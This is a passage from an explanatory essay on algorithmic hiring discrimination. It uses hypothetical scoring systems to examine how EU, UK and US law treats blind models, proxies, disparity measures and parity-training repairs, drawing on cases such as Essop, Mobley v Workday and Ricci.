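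Another reply is that discrimination depends on how others perceive a person, which an experimenter can change without changing anyone's race. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, question whether researchers can equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. The reply is also hard to apply to a blind model, since it is unclear what it would mean for the model to perceive someone's sex.

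*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed defence, comparing race to a colour. Suppose a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. It is true both that the bird pecked because the object was crimson and that it pecked because the object was red. Red is a more general description of shades such as crimson and scarlet, not something additional to them. An object cannot be changed from red to blue without changing its exact shade, but its being red still causes the pecking.

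In the same way, Mossé and colleagues treat race as a general description of many more specific attributes and social relations. A researcher first states which attributes make up race, and then tests whether changing them changes the outcome. It is no longer a problem that race cannot be changed without changing its parts, since the same is expected of any general description. The method requires that different ways of making the same general change have the same or nearly the same effect. The bird, for example, responds the same way whether the object changes from crimson to cyan or from scarlet to turquoise.

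System A meets this requirement if the feature is part of what makes up sex. Changing a woman who scores 65 into a man always removes the feature, so the employer hires her. In System B, the employer would hire her if she became a man without the feature, but reject her if she became like one of the hundred men with it. Sex therefore has no single effect on her result, although it has the same effect in most versions of the change.

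This defence rebuts the claim that causal models cannot represent socially constructed traits, but it does not remove the choice shown in the table above. Mossé and colleagues say that researchers still have to make moral judgements about which comparison is relevant, and that their framework makes those judgements explicit so that others can challenge them. An expert who tells a court that a model had "no effect of sex" should therefore have to say which traits were held constant, and why.

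Some tests do not depend on this debate. For example, an auditor can delete the feature from System B and rerun the model without imagining anyone as a different sex. But the result cannot show whether the women lost their jobs because of their sex or because of something that most women and a few men have in common.

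## Proving and answering a claim of indirect discrimination

A woman rejected for a job who claims indirect discrimination has to identify a practice and show that it disadvantaged women, herself included, before the employer has to justify it. She can win even if nobody can explain why the model rejects women more often than men, so in such cases indirect discrimination is easier to claim than direct discrimination.

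### Naming the practice and choosing the pool

A claimant can challenge the whole model, one of its inputs or the cutoff, and her choice affects how strong her figures look. System C requires everyone to score 60, but the women's scores run only from 0 to 80. With the same scores and other cutoffs, the employer would get these results:

| Cutoff | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
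| 40 | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 500 | 375 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 400 | 250 | 0.625 |
| 70 | 300 | 125 | 0.42 |

The score does much less harm to women if the employer uses it to reject the weakest applicants than if it uses it to pick the best. A claimant should therefore challenge the cutoff as well as the score, since an employer with a good reason for using the score may have no particular reason for choosing 60 rather than 50. Against Systems A and B, the most precise challenge is to the penalty on the feature. But an applicant rarely knows that the feature exists, so she will usually have to start by challenging the whole model.

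The pool is the set of people whose results the court compares. Under the UK's statutory code of practice, the pool should generally include everyone the practice affects, for better or worse, which here means all 2,000 applicants. An employer may prefer a narrower pool, such as the applicants who scored at least 70. System A hires everyone in that pool, so the disparity disappears. UK judges have warned against such a pool because it includes only people who meet the condition that the claimant is challenging.

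In the United States, the pool may extend beyond the people who applied. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) gives the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn, whose numbers could be compared with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some claims have failed because the claimant chose too broad a population.

### Why the claimant need not explain the gap

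The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before they could be promoted to certain grades. The judgment in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* records that a firm of occupational psychologists compared the pass rates in 2010. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3 per cent of the rate for white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4 per cent of the rate for younger ones. The likelihood of either gap arising by chance was 0.1 per cent. Nobody knew why these candidates did worse. The Court of Appeal held that the 49 claimants had to prove the reason, but in 2017 the Supreme Court held that they did not.

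Lady Hale pointed out that no version of the legal definition of indirect discrimination had ever required an explanation of why a practice disadvantages a group. A direct claim needs a causal link between the characteristic and the treatment, whereas an indirect claim needs one between the practice and the disadvantage. The reason a group finds a requirement harder to meet may be biological, social or another of the employer's rules. It does not have to be unlawful or within the employer's control. A claimant challenging an opaque model can therefore rely on its results without identifying the feature that produced them.

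The Home Office objected that undeserving candidates would benefit from the claims of deserving ones. Lady Hale replied that an employer can still show that the practice did not harm a particular claimant, for example if she failed because she did not prepare or did not finish the test. This matters for System B, where only 90 of the 690 rejected women missed out on a job because of the higher cutoff. A woman who scored 45 was not one of them, and in System B the score itself does not favour men. Under System C, a woman with the same score has a better argument, because the score may be what put her at a disadvantage.

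### How large the gap has to be

American regulators have often begun with the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate suggests a disparate impact. All three hiring systems fall below that threshold. System B's ratio is 0.795, and it would have met the threshold if three more women had been hired.

Watkins and Chen trace the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. Its drafters wanted a statistical test but knew that the officials enforcing the guidance could not run one. They chose 80 per cent as a compromise between those who favoured 70 and those who favoured 90. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 and explained that it was a practical way to find serious discrepancies, not a legal definition. Some fairness software nevertheless calls the ratio itself "disparate impact", which may lead a developer to think that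 a ratio of 0.81 makes a model lawful. But Watkins and Chen cite a federal case in which satisfying the rule was not enough to defeat a claim.

The rule also ignores the size of the pool. If 20 men and 20 women apply and the employer hires eight men and six women, the ratio is 0.75, but one more woman would raise it to 0.875. Courts give more weight to significance tests, which measure how easily a gap could arise by chance. One common test divides the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference if both sexes had the same prospects:

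*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the men's and women's selection rates, *p* is the rate for everyone together, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of men and women. For System A, *p* is 0.35 and the standard error is about 0.021, so the gap of 0.10 is 4.7 standard errors. The gaps for Systems B and C are 3.8 and 7.2 standard errors. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the US Supreme Court indicated that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would be hard to attribute to chance. All three gaps exceed that, and System B's would still exceed it, at 3.6, with the three extra women.

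A significance test has the opposite weakness in a very large pool. If 100,000 men and 100,000 women applied and the employer selected 40 per cent of the men and 39 per cent of the women, the gap would be 4.6 standard errors, although few people would call it a serious disadvantage. A court needs to know both how large a gap is and how likely it is to be due to chance. The EU and UK definitions set no threshold for either.

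### Comparing like with like

Neither measure accounts for differences between the applicants. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell have proposed one for European cases that does, called conditional demographic disparity. Demographic disparity is the share of women among the people rejected minus their share among the people hired. In System A, women make up 53.8 per cent of those rejected and 42.9 per cent of those hired, a disparity of about 11 percentage points. The conditional version calculates this disparity within groups of similar applicants, then averages the results, giving larger groups more weight.

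The table divides applicants by score (below 60, 60 to 70, or above 70) and then by whether they have the feature. A group in which everyone gets the same decision counts as zero.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.795 | 0.625 |
| Gap in standard errors | 4.7 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Disparity among all applicants, in points | 11.0 | 8.8 | 17.1 |
| Disparity within score bands, in points | 10 | 8 | 0 |
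| Disparity within groups with and without the feature, in points | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |

Comparing people with similar scores reveals the double standard in Systems A and B, and removes the whole disparity in System C. Comparing people with the same feature also removes the disparity in A and B, even though the feature causes it. In System B, for example, women are 90 per cent of both the hired and the rejected people who have the feature.

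The result therefore depends on which differences the employer may use to explain its decisions. Few people would object to comparing Berkeley's applicants within departments, provided the departments had good reasons for their different admission rates. But if managers underrate women, comparing applicants with the same score hides the disadvantage. The measure is useful because the employer has to state which differences it relies on, but a court still has to decide whether they are legitimate.

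### Blind systems in Bologna and on Facebook

The Italian ruling on delivery riders, made by a court in Bologna on 31 December 2020, concerned Deliveroo's system for ranking riders, which *Counterfactual fairness* describes. Riders booked their shifts on Mondays. The highest-ranked group could start booking at 11:00, the middle group at 15:00 and the lowest at 17:00, when few shifts were left. One rider testified that someone in the top group could book up to 40 hours, while someone in the bottom group could book only one or two. Riders moved down if they missed shifts they had booked or worked less often at busy times such as weekend evenings.

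Three unions complained that this penalised riders who went on strike. The company replied that the algorithm was "blind" to the reasons for an absence, and that a striker could keep his points by logging in without delivering anything. The judge rejected this argument because a rider would have had to turn up for work to strike without a penalty. The court found indirect discrimination because treating every absence alike put people with legitimate reasons for being absent, including illness or childcare, at a disadvantage.

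The company never told the court exactly how the ranking worked, but witnesses and documents were enough to establish that anyone who joined a strike would lose points. The unions did not need figures on how strikers had fared. A claimant can use the same method against a hiring model if she knows one of its rules, such as a penalty for career breaks; otherwise she needs statistics.

Two equality bodies have considered how Facebook chooses which users see a job advert. Campaigners had placed job adverts without asking Facebook to favour either sex, and found that it showed some mostly to men and others mostly to women. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that this was unlawful sex discrimination. In October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits called the delivery system indirect discrimination. These bodies' decisions are not binding in the way court judgments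 are.

Claimants can usually see a system's results but not its calculations, so they claim indirect discrimination because that is what their evidence supports. Rulings on these claims therefore leave open whether a system that never uses the protected characteristic can discriminate directly.

### *Mobley v Workday*

The leading American case began in 2023, and no court has yet ruled on whether the software involved discriminates. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression and graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to receive and screen applications, and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing for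 that employer on contract.

Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, and Workday argued that discrimination law does not cover a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024). Federal employment law also covers an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let Workday reject applicants on their behalf. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over forty, which is not an agent because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

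Judge Lin also allowed Mobley's disparate impact claims on race, age and disability to proceed. The practice he challenged was the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants. At this stage, the tools could vary between employers as long as they plausibly shared a discriminatory component. Mobley had no selection rates for any group, but Judge Lin likened his record to that of more than a hundred qualified applicants like him all failing to get a job with one employer.

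The comparison helped Mobley when he only had to make a plausible allegation, but it would be weak evidence at trial. His applications all share the strengths and weaknesses of one CV, unlike applications from a hundred different people. A court could not use his rejections to separate the effects of his race, his age and some unrelated gap in his experience.

Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She accepted that the tools could plausibly have inferred Mobley's race from his college and his age from his year of graduation. But he argued only that Workday was aware of its tools' discriminatory effects, which does not amount to intent. He may ask to restore these claims if he finds evidence of intent. The ruling is an example of American law treating the use of a proxy as disparate impact when nobody is shown to have chosen the proxy for a discriminatory purpose.

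In May 2025, the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim. The proposed group covered people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Workday objected that employers used its tools differently and that applicants had different qualifications. Judge Lin held that the applicants were alike in the way that mattered, because all of them had allegedly had to compete on unequal terms. She could decide for the whole group whether the system disadvantages older applicants. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the group does not include people whom an employer screened only by criteria it had chosen itself.

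The rulings of 2026 concerned evidence and the scope of the case:

- **Bias testing.** On 29 May, a magistrate judge held that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that the data was privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had not given up that protection by telling the public that it tests for bias.
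- **Applicant data.** The same ruling refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, because the claimants had not shown that Workday controlled it. According to Strydom, the court held in July that Workday did not possess the data either, since it sits in separate customer accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely. The claimants did obtain Workday's reports to the government on its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.
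- **California law.** On 22 June, Judge Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination statute, even for applicants who live elsewhere. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain, the claimants had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also kept a claim that the software infers illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the claimants had not asked for permission to add it.

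Workday denies the allegations. After the June ruling, it said that its technology uses only job qualifications, not protected traits, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. This does not answer a disparate impact claim, because a job qualification can also disadvantage a protected group, as the high school diploma requirement did in *Griggs*.

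On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse the claimants' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the claimants obtained does not include it. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

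Workday also points out that the claimants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If older applicants did just as badly at employers without the features, the features would probably not be the cause. But the claimants' reports can't show this, because they come from people who joined the case after being rejected and who would describe rejections whether or not the software was biased. A proper comparison needs the selection rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer. The employers hold that data, so the rulings on access to it may matter as much to the outcome as the rulings on the law.

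### Legitimate aim, suitability and necessity

Once the claimant has shown a disadvantage, the employer has to justify the practice. The European test comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, the 1986 case about a department store whose pension scheme excluded part-time workers. The company said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse to work in the late afternoon and on Saturdays. The Court of Justice left the national court to decide whether excluding them met a real business need and was a suitable and necessary way to meet it.

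An employer can usually name a legitimate aim for a hiring model easily, such as recruiting people who will do the job well. Kelly-Lyth thinks saving money would probably not be enough on its own. She also suggests that a court could reject the aim of finding applicants who fit the company's culture, if that only means finding people like the existing staff. A model is suitable if it actually helps to achieve the aim. It is necessary if no less discriminatory option would achieve the aim, and if it strikes an acceptable balance between the employer's interests and those of the people the model affects.

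Despite its name, the American defence of business necessity may only require an employer to show that its hiring requirement is connected to its goals, according to Watkins and Chen. Regulators may ask more of lenders, including evidence that they chose the least discriminatory model among those valuable enough to their business.

### Whether accuracy justifies a model

Philipp Hacker, whose argument Kelly-Lyth quotes, expects that predictive models will usually pass the European test. Prediction will often provide the legitimate aim. A model that predicts well will probably do better than any human procedure, so the employer can say that nothing else is as effective. He also thinks the employer does not have to explain the factors behind the model's output, because the legal question is whether the procedure works.

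Kelly-Lyth replies with her example of the suitability score, which predicts promotions accurately but may only reproduce managers' preference for men. She proposes that courts ask employers to explain why the features a model uses are appropriate for the job. She concedes that existing case law may support Hacker here, but argues that the legislation does not require courts to follow it. Michael Selmi, whom she cites, doubts that an American court would accept a correlation alone with success at work, especially if the employer had trained the model on biased data.

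The hiring example shows that accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the score does measure how well people will do the job. Systems A and B each hire 700 people. The employer could also fill 700 posts, with 350 men and 350 women, by ignoring the feature and hiring everyone who scores at least 65.

| | System A | System B | Score only, cutoff of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hired | 700 | 700 | 700 |
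| Agreement with past decisions | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Average score of those hired | 82.1 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.795 | 1 |

System A matches past decisions perfectly, and the simple cutoff matches them least well of the three. Yet the simple cutoff selects better workers, because it replaces men who scored between 60 and 65 with women who scored between 65 and 70. The five points of accuracy that the employer would give up come entirely from the recruiters' double standard. An employer that defends System A by its accuracy therefore shows only that the system copies the recruiters well.

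American courts have dealt with a similar problem with written tests. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), an employer tried to validate its aptitude tests by comparing employees' results with their supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court found this inadequate, partly because nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had applied. A model trained on managers' appraisals is open to the same objection.

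Labels that look like plain facts can also be biased. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied data from COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The data records arrests, which depend on where and whom the police choose to search as well as on who commits crimes. They found that the data was racially biased and that common statistical models trained on it made the bias worse. They conclude that a fairness correction may do little or no harm to accuracy in predicting actual crime, even if it lowers agreement with the arrest records. They acknowledge that no reliable data exists on who commits crimes. Without it, it is hard to prove that fairness corrections endanger the public or to measure how much they improve predictions of crime.

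Hacker's argument is stronger when the outcome does not depend on anyone's opinion, as when a motor insurer predicts the cost of claims. Accuracy is then good evidence that a model is suitable, but it does not show that the model is necessary. Hacker compares the model with human decision-makers, when the employer or insurer could often have used a different model instead.

The same reply applies to an employer that defends a model as less biased than the people it replaced. System B improves on the recruiters, but the employer could have removed the gap altogether by dropping the feature. Kelly-Lyth argues that the duty to use the least biased option may also require an employer to make reasonable efforts to reduce a model's bias before using it.

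### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Computer scientists have found that almost any prediction problem has several models with the same accuracy. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, call this "model multiplicity". It matters to discrimination law because equally accurate models can be wrong about different people.

Suppose that 400 of the men and 400 of the women who apply would do the job well. One model wrongly rejects 100 of these women and makes no other mistakes. Another wrongly rejects only 50 of these men and 50 of these women. Both models are right about 95 per cent of the 2,000 applicants, but the impact ratio is 0.75 for the first and 1 for the second. An employer that tested only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the second model, and might never find out that it existed.

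An equally accurate model with a smaller gap may not exist. If the score in System C predicted perfectly who will succeed, any change would add a mistake, so every model with a smaller gap would be less accurate. The more mistakes a model makes, the more freedom the developer has to change which mistakes it makes, and predictions about people's careers are usually far from perfect. Black and colleagues' finding is therefore a good reason to expect that a search will often succeed. But the finding is about how often equally accurate models exist, and it does not show how often one of them has a much smaller gap.

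A search for better models can produce chance findings, just as a search for proxies can. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the standard error of the gap is about two percentage points, so the model with the smallest gap among hundreds may have the smallest gap only by chance. A claimant's expert should therefore check that model on new applicants before telling a court that a better model was available.

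Some alternatives do not need a new model. The employer using System C could interview everyone who scored at least 40. This would raise the impact ratio at the screening stage from 0.625 to 0.83, but the employer would have to interview 1,100 people instead of 650. A court would have to decide whether it is reasonable to expect the extra interviews, and whether they would simply exclude the same women later. If managers' appraisals underrate women, a better alternative is to train the model on a fairer measure of performance.

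The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Essop* also decided Mr Naeem's case, which shows why a claimant should raise alternatives early. Mr Naeem was an imam who worked as a prison chaplain on a pay scale that rewarded length of service. The Prison Service had not given Muslim chaplains salaried posts before 2002, so in 2011 Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average, compared with £33,811 for Christian chaplains. The Court agreed that the scale put Muslims at a disadvantage, but the employment tribunal had accepted that the Prison Service needed time to move to a shorter scale, and he lost.

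An appeal tribunal had suggested other solutions, such as backdating his length of service. Lady Hale held that a tribunal must consider alternatives that are obvious or that the claimant suggests, but that a higher court cannot consider alternatives that nobody explored fully at the original hearing. The burden of justifying the practice remains on the employer, but a claimant challenging a blind model should ask at the start which other models the employer tested, what their results were for men and women, and why it rejected them.

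In Europe, an employer has to prove that its model was necessary, so never having looked for a less discriminatory alternative should count against it. In the United States, the claimant has to find the alternative, often without access to the employer's model or the data needed to build another. Watkins and Chen note that a bank that discovers a less discriminatory model while preparing its defence has to use it. A bank that expects this may prefer not to look for one.

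## When repairing a disparity becomes direct discrimination

An employer has to know each applicant's sex to find a gap between men and women. If it then uses that knowledge to change who gets the jobs, a man who loses out may claim that it rejected him because of his sex. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled that Title VII does not require members of a majority group to provide more evidence than other claimants. An employer may therefore face an indirect discrimination claim if it leaves the gap alone, and a direct claim, usually with no defence, if it closes the gap by using applicants' sex to decide who gets the jobs.

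How hard the dilemma is depends on what causes the gap. In Systems A and B, the higher cutoff for people with the feature causes it, and a single cutoff of 65 removes the gap. The men who lose jobs as a result cannot complain of a double standard, because everyone now faces the same cutoff.

System C already has one cutoff for both sexes, and its gap comes from the women's lower scores. To fill the same 650 posts with equal numbers of men and women, the employer would need a cutoff of 54 for women and 67.5 for men. A man who scores 65 would then be rejected, while a woman who scores 55 would be hired. His claim would look much like the claims of the women System A rejects.

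### The most accurate way to close a gap

Lipton and colleagues prove that separate cutoffs are the most accurate way to reduce a gap in selection rates. Suppose the employer knows each applicant's probability *p* of doing the job well, given sex and everything else in the application. If it ignores parity, it makes the most correct decisions by hiring everyone whose *p* is at least 0.5. Hiring a person instead of rejecting them changes the expected number of correct decisions by *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Hiring a woman with a probability of 0.45 therefore lowers that number by 0.1, while hiring one with a probability of 0.2 lowers it by 0.6. Similarly, among the men it would otherwise hire, rejecting those just above 0.5 lowers the number least.

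Whatever share of each sex the employer ends up hiring, it does best by taking the people with the highest probabilities in each group. That means one threshold *t* for each sex *z*:

hire if *P*(*y* = 1 | *x*, *z*) ≥ *t*<sub>*z*</sub>

The rule has this form whether the employer wants equal selection rates, a maximum difference between them or a minimum impact ratio. It also has this form if the employer requires that no woman lose a job she would otherwise have had. A model that does not use sex can be as accurate as this rule at the same selection rates only if it makes the same decisions.

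The theorem assumes that the employer knows the true probabilities, and it measures accuracy against the labels. In System A's data, the recruiters rejected every woman who scored below 70, so each of those women has a probability of zero. Measured accuracy then gives no reason to prefer a woman who scores 69 to one who scores 9. Separate cutoffs would not help either, because a single cutoff of 65 already matches 95 per cent of those labels, the most that any rule hiring equal numbers of men and women can match. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that error rates are a bad measure of what is lost by making decisions fairer when the way of counting errors is biased. The theorem supports separate cutoffs mainly in cases like System C, and only if the labels are sound.

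### Training with the group and deciding without it

Developers who want to avoid openly setting different cutoffs for different groups often use the protected characteristic during training and withhold it from the trained model. Lipton and colleagues call such methods disparate learning processes. One method adds to the training objective a penalty that grows with the gap between the groups. Another changes some of the labels before training begins. A third, which *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes, trains a second network to guess the characteristic from the first network's predictions, and rewards the first network for making that difficult.

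Lipton and colleagues' hair-length simulation shows how these methods can go wrong. They generated 2,000 applicants and used 70 per cent of them for training. Under the old practice, an applicant with nine years' experience had about a 5 per cent chance of being hired, and one with twelve years had about a 99 per cent chance. The model trained for parity raised the women's selection rate to about 105 per cent of the men's, but in doing so it selected some long-haired men with much less experience and rejected several short-haired women with twelve years or more.

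The same thing happens in System C if the employer adds a feature that 90 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men have and that is otherwise unrelated to the score. The table compares cutoffs based on sex with cutoffs based on this feature.

| | System C unchanged | Cutoffs based on sex | Cutoffs based on the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs | 60 for everyone | 54 for women, 67.5 for men | 52.3 with the feature, 69.2 without |
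| Men and women hired | 400 and 250 | 325 and 325 | 325 and 325 |
| Average score of those hired | 76.2 | 75.4 | 74.9 |
| Women who lose a job | Not applicable | 0 | About 11 |
| Men who gain a job | Not applicable | 0 | About 8 |

The cutoffs based on the feature have to be further apart because the feature misses some women and includes some men. The employer gets weaker recruits, and about 11 women are left worse off by a repair that should have helped them. A cautious American lawyer might still prefer this model because it never receives anyone's sex.

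Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real data on about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers simulated bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. Sex was hard to predict from the other inputs (AUC 0.59). A model trained for parity changed 43 admissions to rejections, including five for women. It could not raise the impact ratio above 0.776, whereas separate thresholds for men and women could have raised it to about 1 while reducing accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

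These methods also give developers an incentive to add inputs that reveal sex and have nothing to do with the job, because those inputs can improve the results.

### Parity training on face images

Lohaus and colleagues tested whether real neural networks behave like the model in the simulation. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as smiling, young and male. From nine of these labels they formed 72 pairs, each with one label as the outcome to predict and another as the protected characteristic. For each pair, they trained networks to minimise

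prediction error + *λ*(*m*₁ − *m*₀)²

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the two groups' average scores and *λ* sets how much parity counts. They used twelve values of *λ*. They then froze each network and checked how well a simple classifier could recover the characteristic from its last layer, the set of numbers from which it computes its answer.

Parity training penalises a network for gaps between groups, such as the sexes. In 71 of the 72 experiments, the protected characteristic was easier to recover from networks trained with a stronger parity penalty, and the trend was statistically significant in 62 of them. When the networks predicted attractiveness and sex was the protected characteristic, recovery improved by more than eight percentage points, to 98 per cent.

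This shows that the networks contained the characteristic, but not that they used it. The researchers therefore built a network that explicitly uses it, with one output, *f*, that predicts the outcome and another, *g*, that predicts the group. Its decisions are based on the sum *f* + *a*₁*g* + *a*₂, which in effect moves the cutoff according to a person's apparent sex. Both outputs come from the same last layer, so the researchers could merge them into one, giving the network the same structure as the others. When predicting attractiveness, its decisions matched those of the parity-trained networks about as closely as those networks matched one another when retrained from different random starting values.

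The researchers then replaced each person's value of *g* with the typical value for the other group. This changed up to 30 per cent of the fairest networks' decisions, while retraining alone changed about 7 per cent. With relabelled training data, the replacement changed up to 35 per cent. When the predicted outcome was smiling, parity training had narrowed the gap only from 15 to 10 percentage points, and few decisions changed.

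These percentages come from a reconstruction of each network's decisions, so they are indirect evidence about the network itself. Photographs also reveal sex far better than most job applications do. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect the same result from methods that remove the characteristic from a network's last layer, though earlier layers might still use it. Hiding sex from the final decisions alone, as the adversary in *BiMi Sheets* does, is less reassuring. If System C hires 325 men and 325 women using separate cutoffs, nobody can guess an applicant's sex from the decision, but sex still determined which cutoff applied.

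### Whether a parity-trained network treats people differently

Lohaus and colleagues argue in three steps that such networks commit disparate treatment under American law:

1. Disparate treatment can rest on a characteristic that the decision-maker inferred, as well as on one it was told.
2. The network with two outputs commits disparate treatment by design, because it changes people's scores according to their inferred race or sex.
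3. The parity-trained networks make much the same decisions, and the legal tests look at systematic behaviour, so those networks commit disparate treatment too.

The first step is sound, since an employer that judges an applicant's race from a photograph can discriminate by race. The case cited as an example of location standing in for race is *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999), about the boundaries of a congressional district. But the Supreme Court held in that case that the legislature's motive was in dispute and had to be decided at trial.

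That detail matters for the third step. Courts accept an employer's systematic different treatment of similar people as evidence of intent. Lohaus and colleagues come close to treating that evidence as the offence itself. An employer that trained a model for parity between men and women would have trouble denying that it considered sex, but a court would still have to decide whether wanting to remove a gap is an intention to discriminate.

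The argument also depends on who counts as similar. Lohaus and colleagues compare people who receive the same score from a network trained only for accuracy. Suppose an employer replaces System A's two cutoffs with a single cutoff of 65 and then applies that test. The test counts a woman who scored 72 and a man who scored 62 as similar, because System A had placed them equally far above their original cutoffs. The repaired system hires her and rejects him, which looks like disparate treatment of the man even though he scored ten points less.

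The researchers suggest a defence. If the accuracy-trained model learned from systematically biased labels, people with the same output may not be similar. They expect this defence to work only in very narrow circumstances, but employers often train hiring models on past decisions or managers' appraisals, so those circumstances may be quite common in recruitment.

If the court instead compares people with the same original score, the argument implies that System A itself directly discriminates. Switching the feature would change the result for all 200 applicants who score between 60 and 70, a tenth of the pool. System A's cutoffs depend on inferred sex, just as a parity-trained network's can, even though the developer trained System A only for accuracy.

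A court that insists on intent may still excuse System A because the employer did not know about the pattern, yet condemn the parity-trained model because its developer deliberately used sex during training. The attempt to remove a disparity would then be treated more harshly than the model that caused it. Lohaus and colleagues' evidence shows that leaving sex out of the inputs is a poor reason to clear either model, but it does not require that result.

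### The American ban on adjusted scores

Congress has directly prohibited one kind of repair, known as within-group scoring. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service used it on an aptitude test, ranking job seekers against others of their own racial or ethnic group. The National Academies described the practice as race-conscious "without question" and reported a dispute over its legality. Supporters saw it as a way to open jobs to Black and Hispanic workers, while critics such as William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, called it intentional discrimination.

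Congress settled the dispute in 1991 by adding a provision to Title VII (U.S. Code, 2011). The provision bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using "different cutoff scores" or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes no exception for adjustments that make the scores more accurate. If a model's score counts as the result of such a test, the ban rules out separate cutoffs of 54 and 67.5 in System C. An employer could argue that software which reads CVs is not a test, but basing a hiring policy on that argument would be risky.

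Courts have not applied the ban to every difference in raw scores. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court considered a fitness test for aspiring FBI agents that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. It held that such standards are lawful if they place an equal burden on men and women, given their physical differences. The court relied on bodily differences between the sexes, not on errors in a score. It would therefore be a considerable stretch for a developer to use the ruling to argue that a lower cutoff for women demands equal ability if managers underrate them.

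### *Ricci* and the timing of a repair

In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for its fire department. When the city saw that only white and Hispanic candidates would be promoted, it discarded the results, saying that Black candidates might otherwise sue for disparate impact. Firefighters who had done well on the exams sued the city and won in *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

According to the court's official summary (U.S. Supreme Court, 2009), an employer may take a race-based step to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. A large gap in results is not enough, because the employer might still be able to justify the test. New Haven lacked strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. The summary describes this standard as consistent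 with the ban on adjusting scores.

Some computer scientists read *Ricci* as a warning never to correct a model after training it. Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, rejects this reading. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Xiang cites, emphasises the disappointed expectations of the firefighters, who had spent a great deal of time and money preparing for the exams. The Court also accepted that the city had deliberately put together racially balanced panels of assessors. It objected to what the city did after learning who had passed.

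On this reading, the employer using System C runs a much greater risk if it withdraws offers from men this year than if it retrains the model before next year's applicants apply. Xiang adds that people rarely make an effort to supply data to an algorithm, so changing the algorithm upsets few expectations. That is often true of data collected online, but less so when a job applicant has spent a weekend on an assessment, so under *Ricci* it is legally safer to change a model between hiring rounds than during one.

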